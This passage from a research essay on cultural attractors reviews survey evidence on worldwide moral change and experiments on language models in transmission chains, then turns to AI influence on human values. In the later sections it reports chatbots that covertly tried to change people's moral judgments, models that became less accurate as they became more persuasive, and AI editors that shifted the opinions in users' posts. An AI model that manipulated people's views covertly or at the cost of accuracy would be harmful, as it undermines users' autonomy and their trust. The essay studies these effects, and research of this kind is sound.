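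Other results supported the theory. When the researchers split the societies at random into two halves, 300 times over, the patterns of change in the two halves always correlated, at between 0.57 and 0.95. Changes in the earlier years of the data correlated with those in the later years at 0.66. Opinions with an advantage also gained support faster in societies that rely more on individualizing arguments.

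Despite these correlations, only 19 of the 33 opinions moved in the predicted direction in the estimates from all the data, while 11 moved the other way. For the other three, either the advantage or the change was zero. Many of the 11 had only a small advantage, so the theory predicts little about them. Sixteen opinions had an advantage of more than 0.3 in one direction or the other, and 13 of these moved as predicted. But 11 of the 13 concern sex, family life or gender roles, and the other two concern the right to protest. So there is good evidence that attitudes to sex and the family have changed in a consistent way around the world, but much less evidence that concern for harm and fairness drives moral change in general. Acceptance of beating children even rose on average in the 35 countries with data, although the argument from harm is plainly against it.

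Strimling and colleagues also calculated each opinion's advantage from *binding* arguments. This advantage correlated with change at −0.65, so opinions that relied on loyalty, authority and purity tended to lose support. They take this as evidence that individualizing arguments specifically drive the trend. But people might have lost respect for religious and traditional authority without finding arguments about harm and fairness any more persuasive. Opinions with individualizing arguments on their side often have binding arguments against them, so the two explanations predict much the same pattern.

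The researchers single out immigrants' rights as a clear failure of the theory. Individualizing arguments strongly favour equal rights for legal immigrants, yet support has fallen. They suggest the theory leaves out changes in the world. The number of migrants has grown, and people may worry about economic and social consequences that moral arguments don't cover. This is plausible, but if circumstances can reverse the effect of such a large advantage in moral arguments, they may also have produced some of the theory's successes.

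The Greek and American ratings of the arguments agreed almost perfectly, at 0.96, which suggests that the ratings are objective. However, the Greeks had signed up to an online research platform, were 32 years old on average and took the survey in English, so they don't represent a very different culture. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (2021), Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues found similar agreement among people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Brazil, but left open whether it extends further.

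All these ratings are also recent, whereas the opinion data go back to the 1980s. The theory assumes that the link between arguments and opinions stays fixed, which Strimling and colleagues acknowledge nobody has tested directly. People in 1981 may not have connected homosexuality with fairness as readily as people do now. If an opinion comes to sound fair partly because it is gaining support, argument advantage would correlate with past change even if it had not caused it. The forecasts of US opinion avoid this problem, but their success was more modest.

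### Moving together and growing apart

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers to 40 questions that the World Values Survey asked in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that countries had become less alike. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, including by 141% for the acceptability of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia.

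The survey added countries over the years, which could by itself have made countries' values appear to diverge. But the 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s also moved apart after the 1990s, although not significantly further between the 2000s and 2010s. The effect across all 40 questions is small. A country's average distance from the world median grew by less than two points on a 100-point scale over the whole period. Most of the divergence is on questions about tolerance and obedience.

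The seven questions on which countries diverged most were about homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide, abortion and whether children should learn obedience. Strimling and colleagues tracked the first six, and all six gained acceptance worldwide. The two studies are compatible because average acceptance can rise while countries move further apart.

This happens whenever countries move in the same direction at different speeds. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two countries accept divorce, and that acceptance then grows by 0.6 log odds per decade in one and 0.2 in the other:

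| Years | Faster country | Slower country | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 20 | 45% | 27% | 18 |
| 60 | 90% | 45% | 45 |
| 100 | 99% | 65% | 34 |
| 200 | 100% | 93% | 7 |

Both countries become more accepting throughout, but the gap between them widens for about sixty years. It closes only when the faster country has few people left to persuade. The World Values Survey data cover only about forty years, so countries could diverge in those data and still agree eventually. Moral argument theory predicts such differences in speed because the change in p is proportional to q, the share of liberals.

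Some real cases fit this pattern. Canada and Hong Kong had similar incomes in 2000, and incomes in both had roughly doubled by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the acceptability of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. According to The Society Pages, acceptance rose broadly between 1981 and 2012, but most slowly in the societies that were least accepting at the start. According to Gallup, acceptance in the countries that now have same-sex marriage rose from below 50% in 2006 and 2007 to 73% by 2015 and then levelled off. In the other countries it stayed low until 2017 and has since risen to 26%.

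Some less accepting countries also appear to be catching up in their acceptance of homosexuality. Axios' *How views on homosexuality vary around the world* (2020) reports Pew Research figures in which acceptance rose between 2013 and 2019 from 15% to 37% in India, from 32% to 54% in South Africa, and from 60% to 72% in the United States, but fell in Greece and Lebanon.

Some countries have moved in opposite directions, which different speeds of change can't explain. The share of Australians naming obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% when the World Values Survey first asked to 18% in the latest data, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. *Social Acceptance of LGBT People in 174 Countries, 1981 to 2017* reports that acceptance rose in the most accepting countries and fell in the least accepting ones, although this polarisation had recently lessened. The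 worldwide average has risen since 1980, according to the Williams Institute's *Social Acceptance of LGBTI People in 175 Countries and Locations* (2021), but an average can rise even while acceptance falls in a substantial group of countries.

Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries' values were becoming more alike. The association between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave of the survey to 0.35 in the seventh. This looks more like each region converging on its own values than all countries moving towards the same ones at different speeds. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth may lead Western countries towards personal freedom while allowing others to affirm their own traditions. In their data, richer countries had more distinctive values in Europe, but not in Asia or Africa. Strimling and colleagues, writing a year later,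 don't discuss these findings.

### A few decades of change

If a lasting feature of human minds were behind the trend, its effects should be visible outside the decades when opinion moved fastest. The longest series on homosexuality, from the General Social Survey's *homosex* question, shows little sign of this. Among Americans who gave an opinion, 11% said in 1973 that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all", compared with only 13% in 1990 and 57% in 2018. If the log odds had risen steadily between 1973 and 2018, the share would have reached 23% by 1990.

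Moral argument theory could explain the delay if few people heard the case for gay rights before 1990, which would make d very small. Strimling told Nautilus that good arguments are not enough and people must also be discussing the question. But then the trend depends on open debate as well as what people find persuasive.

The American trend has since reversed. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 62% in 2026. Among Republicans it fell by 21 points, to 35%, while among Democrats it hardly changed and stands at 81%. The model can't produce this decline, because conservatives change by dsq(l − c) per step, which can't be negative while liberals are the more accepting group. Republicans aren't exactly the theory's moral conservatives, but the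 mismatch between the model and the data is large, and it concerns the issue with the biggest argument advantage. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders campaigned against diversity programmes.

Other attitudes have also stalled. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that five of 20 behaviours, including gambling and birth control, became less acceptable in a single year, although most of the 20 remain more acceptable than they were 25 years ago. A few years of decline don't refute a theory about long-run trends, and its proponents accept that political events can outweigh arguments for a time. But these data cover only about four or five decades, and less for much of the world.

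Wealth also grew during those decades. *Cultures and Persons* describes research by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who found that values emphasising personal freedom had risen in almost every country sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. In Welzel's analysis, wealth and these values promote each other. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* sets out the dispute over which came first. Wealth and arguments could both explain the change, since people who grow up in security tend to rely more on individualizing arguments. Growing wealth would then raise q and speed up the process the theory describes.

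This evidence doesn't show an attractor in Sperber's sense. An attractor requires that people who learn one version of a value tend to turn it into another, but surveys record only how many people hold each opinion. The same totals could result from persuasion, from young people replacing old ones or from people following the majority. If moral argument theory is right, the process is selection among opinions that people already hold. The reason for the selection may well be widely shared, since people in every society with data rely more on harm and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. But which opinions are selected also depends on those on offer and on the arguments people hear, some of which now come from AI systems. The trend is therefore best understood as a selection effect that wealth and open debate did much to speed up. Jackson and Medvedev say their result may be specific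 to the period after decolonisation and the Cold War.

New data could change this judgment. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey runs from 2024 to 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*, and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began fieldwork in December 2025. Countries are more likely to end up with the same values if the slower ones are now closing the gap, as in the later rows of the table of two countries, and less likely if Pakistan and Australia are still moving apart on obedience. diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026) presents the Greek results but leaves the comparison with other countries for later. In Greece, support for a strong leader unconstrained by parliament and elections has nearly doubled since 2017, to 17.7%.

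## Where language models pull the texts they pass on

Some of the arguments people hear now come from language models, and these models increasingly work from text that other models wrote. One model may condense a news story, a second translate the summary and a third rewrite it for a new audience. Researchers study such sequences with transmission chains made up only of models. These chains can run for fifty or a hundred steps, whereas most human chains stop after three or four. They also show which attractors can arise when no human remembers or retells the text.

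### Human-like biases in an early chatbot

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took material from five earlier experiments with people and gave it to ChatGPT-3, in the version of January 2023. The prompt asked for a shorter version of the story and allowed the model to omit information. The researchers then fed the summary back in as the next story, for three steps in all, and ran each chain five times. They had preregistered the prediction that the model would favour the same content as people, and it did in all five experiments:

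| Content the model retained more of | Compared with | Advantage (percentage points retained) |
|---|---|---|
| details that fit gender stereotypes | details that contradict them | 6 |
| negative events | positive events | 12 |
| social information, including gossip | other information | 32 |
| ways a product could hurt someone | its other flaws and neutral facts | 52 |
| social, negative and biologically impossible details in creation myths | other details in the myths | 8 |

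The model also resolved ambiguity the way people had. When one story said a man "took" an old woman's bag, the model usually retold it as theft rather than help.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace these biases to the training text. People have long preferred to write down and repeat threats and gossip, so a model that learns from their writing picks up the same emphasis. But the model has the whole story in front of it and doesn't have to remember it as people do, and two small differences suggest that its biases arise in a different way. The model retained gossip better than other social information, while people had remembered both equally well. The model also favoured stereotypical details from the first step, whereas surprising details have an early advantage in human chains.

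Most of the change happened in the first summary, so the experiment shows more about summarising than about long-run transmission. Acerbi and Stubbersfield also warn that the results may not hold for later models.

### Measuring the pull

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, set out to locate attractors and measure their strength. They passed 20 texts written by people down chains of 50 steps. Each chain had one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and two sizes of Llama 3, and in the main experiment each chain used only one of them. Software measured four properties at every step:

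- **toxicity**, the probability, according to a classifier, that the text is rude or disrespectful
- **positivity**, from −1 for very negative to 1 for very positive
- **difficulty**, roughly the years of schooling a reader needs
- **length**, in characters

Perez and colleagues then fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value at the end of the chain from its value in the original text:

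final value = I + s × initial value.

If the slope s were 1, texts would keep all their differences, while at a slope of 0 they would end at the same value on average wherever they started. Another 50 steps would apply the same line again. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating this leads to I/(1 − s), where I is the line's intercept. That value is the attractor's position, and 1 − s is its strength. Suppose that texts with a positivity of −0.5 end at 0.2 on average, and texts with a positivity of 0.5 end at 0.6. Then I and s are both 0.4, so the attractor is at about 0.67 and has a strength of 0.6. The 25% for the norm about lying came from the same calculation, but the line there described a single step.

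Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but this result is weaker than it sounds because any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies. A straight line also allows only one resting point, so the method can't represent a property that settles in two places, as positivity did with both Llama models. The differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractor, with nearly all texts scoring close to zero within a few steps. Length had a weaker one, and the direction of change varied by model. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer.

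Attraction also depended on the instruction, and was strongest for "continue" and weakest for "rephrase". A model told to preserve the meaning has to keep each output close to its input, so the original text still has some influence at step 50. An instruction to continue leaves most choices to the model, whose tendencies are the same at every step. To check this, Perez and colleagues ran further experiments that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed, and again found that more freedom meant stronger attraction. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, strengthened attraction in the two more restrictive tasks but not in "continue", perhaps because randomness weakens the influence of the original text, which is already slight in "continue".

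If people behave as language models do, ordinary chain experiments may underestimate the pull on values. Participants in most of these experiments do something like rephrasing, but parents seldom try to repeat their own parents' lessons word for word.

A single step can also be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama model's after the first step, but by the ninth step the Llama texts were much less toxic. All six models date from 2023 or 2024. Later experiments test newer models but use different designs.

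### Stable topics and changing words

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence over and over, and found that the chains don't always settle. When a model always picked the most probable next word, the chain soon entered a loop. Qwen2.5 alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", and Llama 3.1 between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". With the usual random sampling, however, 66% to 76% of GPT-4o-mini's chains, depending on the type of text, were still producing new sentences after 450 steps. When the researchers alternated GPT-4o-mini with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, some sentences recurred but others kept changing.

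This is compatible with the results of Perez and colleagues, because a text's wording can keep changing while its tone stays much the same. Whether a chain has converged depends on what the investigator measures, just as whether piety faded in the earlier example of the mother and son depended on the choice of unit.

Loops that pass through pictures seem to lose variety as well. In 2025, Hintze and colleagues connected the image generator SDXL in a loop with LLaVA, a model that describes images. According to their paper's title, such loops "converge to generic visual motifs". The *'AI mode collapse' directory* lists the paper among many others on repetitive AI output. A caption presumably leaves out most of a picture's details, so the generator must supply its own.

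### Models that learn from models

In all these chains the models stay the same, but Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, studied models that learn from their predecessors, which is closer to iterated learning. "Model collapse" is the loss of variety when models train on text from other models. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them to write the next generation's passages. Because every learner started as a copy of the same model, they all had the same prior, as Griffiths and Kalish's convergence result requires.

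The language became more regular and less varied. In a test set of English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%, and rare irregular forms such as "wrung" were among the first to disappear. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions lost 68% of their diversity, while the most common quarter lost 12%. Five runs with different random seeds all ended with 85% to 89% regular verbs.

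Those five runs began with the same kind of text, so we would expect them to agree. A better test started from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Guo and colleagues measured how systematically the form of a sentence reflected its meaning. With natural text, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The artificial text started higher, at 0.52, but its final score of 0.33 was close to that of the natural text.

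Filtering changed where the language ended up. In one condition, another model scored the passages on whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether they were coherent and whether they could survive being summarised. Only the best 70% went into training, and the language's final score was 0.48, compared with 0.31 without filtering. Keeping a random 70% made almost no difference. Filtering by score is a form of selection, and it moves the resting point, as selection does in the models of human culture. The resulting profile concerns grammar rather than morals, but developers also filter training text for other qualities.

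### Political arguments and emotions

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains with content closer to values. They told Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent, and they ran each text through 100 chains of 100 steps.

The clearest attractor was in how confident the texts sounded. Ten texts made the same claims about artificial sweeteners in tones ranging from very hesitant (2.4 on a ten-point scale) to absolutely certain (7.2). The model made the hesitant texts firmer and the certain ones more cautious, and all ten chains ended close to 4.4.

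Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote political texts that each gave two arguments for a proposal and two against it. One proposal was to allow apartment buildings in areas reserved for single-family houses, and the other was to let a controversial speaker appear at a university. On each side, one argument was of a type that people tend to find persuasive and the other was weaker. By the end, the texts retained 25% of the key content of the strong arguments and 14% of the key content of the weak ones. They retained about the same share of the arguments for (19%) and against (20%).

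The strong arguments had little or no advantage when each argument was passed on alone. The environmental case for apartment buildings, for example, kept 34% of its content alone but only 14% alongside the other arguments. Gemini lost some of the debate's content but did not pull these texts towards either side. In a separate study, a balanced text presented three views on the use of personal data, and on average fewer than one was still recognisable at the end. These measures rely on key words and phrases, so they count some paraphrases as losses.

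Some emotions lasted much better than others. Five versions of a social media post announced the same job change with anxiety, anger, joy, hope or disgust. After 100 steps, an AI judge still assigned 96% of the anxious posts, 94% of the angry ones and 89% of the joyful ones to their original emotion. The figure was 32% for hope and only 4% for disgust. Most of the posts that began with disgust now expressed hope.

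Models can also pull each other's replies closer together in conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They compared the replies as points in a numerical space where similar texts lie close together. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies moved towards a region characteristic of that model, largely regardless of the topic. When two different models debated, their replies ended an average of 24% closer together than when each model debated itself.

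The models influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual end points, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Navarro and colleagues' simulations had a similar imbalance between strongly and weakly biased learners.

Much of this influence was on style, such as flattery or comments on the conversation itself, but the models' opinions also differed. The models filled in a questionnaire after each turn. In discussions where no participant had to take a side, Grok 4.1's answers settled on the supportive side of a five-point scale, and Claude Haiku's settled somewhat below the midpoint.

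### What training changes

Developers usually make a chatbot by pre-training a base model on a huge collection of text, most of it written by people, and then post-training it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Perez and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Mixtral and the larger Llama 3. Post-training raised the attractor for difficulty and lowered the one for length. It strengthened the attractor for toxicity but barely changed its position, so the base models already tended toward mild language. Perez and colleagues suggest that developers may have removed toxic text before pre-training. If so, even a base model reflects its developer's choices as well as human writing.

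*models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post from a research training programme, followed versions of the open model Olmo through post-training. At each stage, two copies talked freely for 30 turns. After training on example answers, they got stuck repeating polite assistant phrases word for word. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, they wrote programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Late in reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, four out of five conversations turned into meditative fragments like "I listen. I wait. I am."

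Five conversations per stage is a very small sample, but pre-training text alone can't explain why the end points moved, because post-training doesn't change that text. An end point also need not reflect anything like a value. One reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* compared reaching one to finishing a bowl of crisps, which a person can do one crisp at a time without wanting to eat the whole bowl.

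Attractors also differ between models from the same developer. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises similar tests on Anthropic's Claude models, with 200 conversations for each. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For the later Opus 4.6, the most common topic was performativity, roughly whether one is merely performing.

Changing the instruction can have a large effect even when the model stays the same. At the end of the emotion chains, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked Gemini to write the message for a human reader instead of another AI. The share of anxious posts that still came across as anxious fell from 96% to 27% in this step, and 55% now expressed hope. Joyful posts stayed joyful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training to be helpful leads the model to present bad news positively when it writes for people.

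### How closely model and human attractors match

The models' biases in passing on texts only partly match people's. ChatGPT-3 favoured threats, bad news and gossip, as people often do, and Gemini preserved the arguments that people find persuasive. But Gemini moved both confident and tentative claims towards moderate confidence, whereas people tend to leave out doubts when they retell something.

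Disgust shows the sharpest contrast between people and models. It seems to have helped some urban legends and rules of etiquette last among people, but Gemini removed it from most posts within ten steps. The comparison is loose because a worker's moral revulsion differs from disgust at a story about maggots, the human bias toward disgusting content varies between cultures, and Ghafouri and Ferrara did not pass their posts along chains of people.

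Where models and people do match, the most obvious explanation is that the models learned from human text. If so, the match adds little evidence about human minds. If a model retains threats because human writers dwell on them, we can confirm from its output that writers do this, but not learn why. A chain of models is therefore a poor substitute for a chain of people for finding out which values human cognition favours.

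Another possibility is that the task itself pushes people and models in the same direction. Anyone shortening a text must drop something, and any learner with a limited sample will see few examples of a rare irregular verb. Guo and colleagues found that the loss of rare forms in their models closely followed a curve from human language data, and argue that a general bias towards simplicity can explain this without any specifically human psychology. But their models had already learned from human text, in which rare verbs are more regular than common ones, so human writing may still be part of the explanation. If Guo and colleagues are right, some attractors would be natural in a sense the baseline proposal doesn't intend, because anything that learns from limited evidence would share them.

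Developers' choices explain the differences between models better than they explain the similarities. Large models learn from much the same public text, yet their outputs differ in style, length and opinion. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI and finds that they differ in how they weigh individualizing concerns, such as harm and fairness, against binding ones. It also finds that models move away from the human pattern as they become more capable. If human text alone determined a model's moral leanings, we would expect more capable models to come closer to that pattern, so post-training is the more likely cause.

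Researchers could separate the three explanations by sending the same text through chains of people, of a base model and of its post-trained version. Partington and colleagues' warnings about purple berries would suit this test, because their American participants gradually turned them into prohibitions. If the base model also produced prohibitions and the post-trained version did not, the developer's training would have caused the difference. If all three chains produced them, human text and the pressure to be brief would both remain possible causes.

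## How AI can exploit or shift what people pass on

The leanings of language models affect human values only if people adopt what the models write and pass it on. AI can influence what people pass on by exploiting an attractor or by shifting it. AI exploits an attractor when it uses people's existing biases to spread chosen content. It shifts an attractor when it changes how content is transformed as it passes between people, either by rewriting what they send each other or by altering the conditions in which they learn and teach.

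Partington and colleagues' purple berries can illustrate the difference between exploiting an attractor and shifting one. Suppose someone wants the islanders to forbid the berries and has a chatbot tell thousands of parents "Don't eat the berries", without a reason. This exploits an attractor, because people tend to turn a bare instruction into a rule, and the islanders will end up forbidding the berries themselves. Now suppose the parents write to their children with an AI assistant that always adds the reason. This shifts the attractor, because fewer children will infer a rule and advice will turn into prohibition less often, even though nobody's mind works differently.

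Shifting is the worse problem for the baseline proposal. After a campaign has exploited people's biases, an investigator can still measure those biases and calculate where they lead. If AI has changed how people transform what they pass on, the measurement includes AI's influence. Exploitation may also cause shifting, since years in a feed that rewards outrage could teach people to produce it.

### Using biases that people already have

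Social media feeds are the most familiar example of exploitation. In *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks*, Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023) argue that people are biased towards learning from information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or from their own group, so algorithms that maximise engagement amplify it. The Conversation's *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other* explains that these biases can be useful in a community, where paying attention to people who break moral norms helps others to sanction them and keep cooperating. In a feed, however, people can fake prestige, and negative and moral content crowds out the rest.

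Ranking posts is cultural selection rather than transformation, but it can still affect norms. According to Kellogg Insight's *Socialized by Social Media*, users who regularly see extreme views with many likes may think these views are common. If people adopt what they take to be the majority view, as in Henrich and Boyd's second model, they could learn a norm that few others hold. But Brady and colleagues offer a framework rather than an experiment. Brady (2023) writes that studies clearly show the amplification of such views, but researchers still dispute whether it polarises people offline.

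A chatbot can make a case to each person separately. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points.

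Models told to fit their arguments to the listener's moral values, a technique called moral reframing, were less persuasive than models given the plain instruction. One would expect the opposite if the models had worked by exploiting moral attractors. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion much better, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. So the models seem to have exploited a general readiness to move towards whichever side offers more apparent evidence. This readiness doesn't lead people towards any particular view, so a persuader on either side can use it. The result doesn't refute moral argument theory, because models given the plain instruction were still free to appeal to harm and fairness.

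The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than its human competitors, who included the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested moral judgments rather than political opinions. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where the first chatbot argued for strictness, and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 where it argued for leniency. Ratings didn't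 change after the neutral conversations.

The larger move towards strictness would fit the drift towards prohibition in the berry experiments, but the two figures are for different acts, and the first comes from only 26 people. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat a test. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, though a chatbot that sometimes argued away from the middle would have been a stronger test.

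### Changing the message and the writer

An AI that edits messages can change them without persuading anybody. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models people's posts on contested topics and told them to improve the writing while preserving its voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts about abortion, feminism and climate change more favourable and posts about atheism less favourable. Models from different companies mostly shifted opinions in the same direction. The models' answers to direct questions only moderately predicted their edits, since the answers favoured atheism but the edits tended to go against it. In attraction theory this is transformation, except that the bias comes from a machine.

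A single line of instructions can change such a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature of the social network X that lets the chatbot Grok add context to posts, and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok supported the author's view in 35% of its claims about the pro-choice posts, but in most of its claims about the pro-life ones. When the researchers removed a guideline that told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

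Writing with a biased assistant can also affect what the writer thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Participants who received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 set up to favour one side were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for that side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The assistant shifted what people wrote by about half a standard deviation but their opinions by only about a fifth of one, so their text would overstate how far their views had moved.

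Newer experiments with 2,582 people, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, also found that users' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) add in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that warnings did not weaken the effect, and that live suggestions shifted attitudes more than reading the same text did.

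In all these experiments, the researchers biased the assistant on purpose. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, instead used GPT-4o without any cultural instructions. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email requesting leave. Common suggestions included pizza and Christmas. Indians who wrote with the suggestions wrote more like Americans than Indians who wrote without them, and sometimes described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The suggestions changed style and content, but the experiment gives no evidence that they changed anyone's preferences.

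Some changes in wording carry over into speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted conversation. They estimated how often people would have said each word that ChatGPT overuses if ChatGPT had not existed, based on a combination of other words with similar past usage. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

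Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that said, for example, "mug" rather than "cup". Three minutes after the game, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. People can evidently pick up a model's habits without being persuaded of anything. Whether they pick up values in the same way is a separate question, because they may have more reason to resist a new value than a word like "mug".

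Rahman and colleagues measured values more directly, by having 200 Americans write advice for people facing real dilemmas and then fill in a standard questionnaire about their own values. Some first talked the dilemma over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value. The others read a fixed list of considerations from the same models. Those who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal goals, such as achievement, relative to concern for others and for social order. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, and all three models moved people in much the same direction.

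AI can also change the environment people learn in. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in experiments that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the preference may have been brief. If it lasts, people will learn more about how to treat each other through AI, whatever the AI tells them.

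### A chain with some AI in it

The example of the norm about lying shows how much difference a small amount of AI could make. (All its numbers are invented.) With the original switching probabilities, 0.1 towards strict and 0.3 towards lenient, the strict share settles at 25%. Now let AI carry 10% of the transmissions, perhaps by summarising what the teacher wrote. The AI leans the other way. It turns lenient into strict with probability 0.3 and strict into lenient with probability 0.1. The average rates become

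lenient to strict: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12

strict to lenient: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28

and the strict share settles at 0.12/(0.12 + 0.28), or 30%.

The same AI has a much larger effect on a community that transmits its norms more faithfully. If the human probabilities are 0.01 and 0.03, the average rates are 0.039 and 0.037, and the strict share settles at 51%. People are still three times as likely to turn a strict norm lenient as the reverse, and AI still handles only one transmission in ten. But people now change the norm so rarely that AI makes about half of the changes.

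A chain made up only of this AI would settle at 75% strict, and the mixed community settles at a weighted average of 25% and 75%. Each side's weight is its share of transmissions multiplied by the sum of its two switching probabilities. In the first community, people have a weight of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, and the AI has a weight of 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. In the second, people's weight falls to 0.036, which is less than the AI's. Weak attraction is easy to override because it reverses so little of the AI's effect in each round. The community also recovers slowly when attraction is weak. The AI moves the second community halfway to 51% in about nine rounds, but people would need 17 rounds without AI to undo half of that change.

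An AI as faithful as the people in the second community would have no such advantage. With probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, it would raise the strict share only to 30%. A tool that rephrases should therefore shift values less than one that writes freely, as Perez and colleagues found for the tone of texts.

Tsirtsis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model of a social network. Each person's opinion is a mixture of an innate opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions of others as they appear after AI has edited them. The AI moves every opinion a fraction 1 − m of the way towards a point that it treats as neutral. The AI's one-off bias is the average change that a single round of editing makes to people's innate opinions. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the community's average opinion eventually shifts by that bias multiplied by

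(1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

With m at 0.9, the multiplier is 0.9 when λ is 0.5, but 4.7 when λ is 0.1. When 60% of users let AI edit their posts in simulations on a real Twitter network, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Stubbornness plays the same role here as strong attraction does in the chain, because it keeps pulling people back. In the model, readers take the edited posts at face value, which is probably too pessimistic once they know AI has edited them.

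### When models also learn from people

In both of these models the AI stays the same, whereas developers train new versions on data from people whom earlier versions may have influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop with a group of N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, trying to estimate an unknown quantity. The people make their own noisy observations and also consult the AI, which learns from their beliefs. Let u be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and v the weight each person gives to the AI's.

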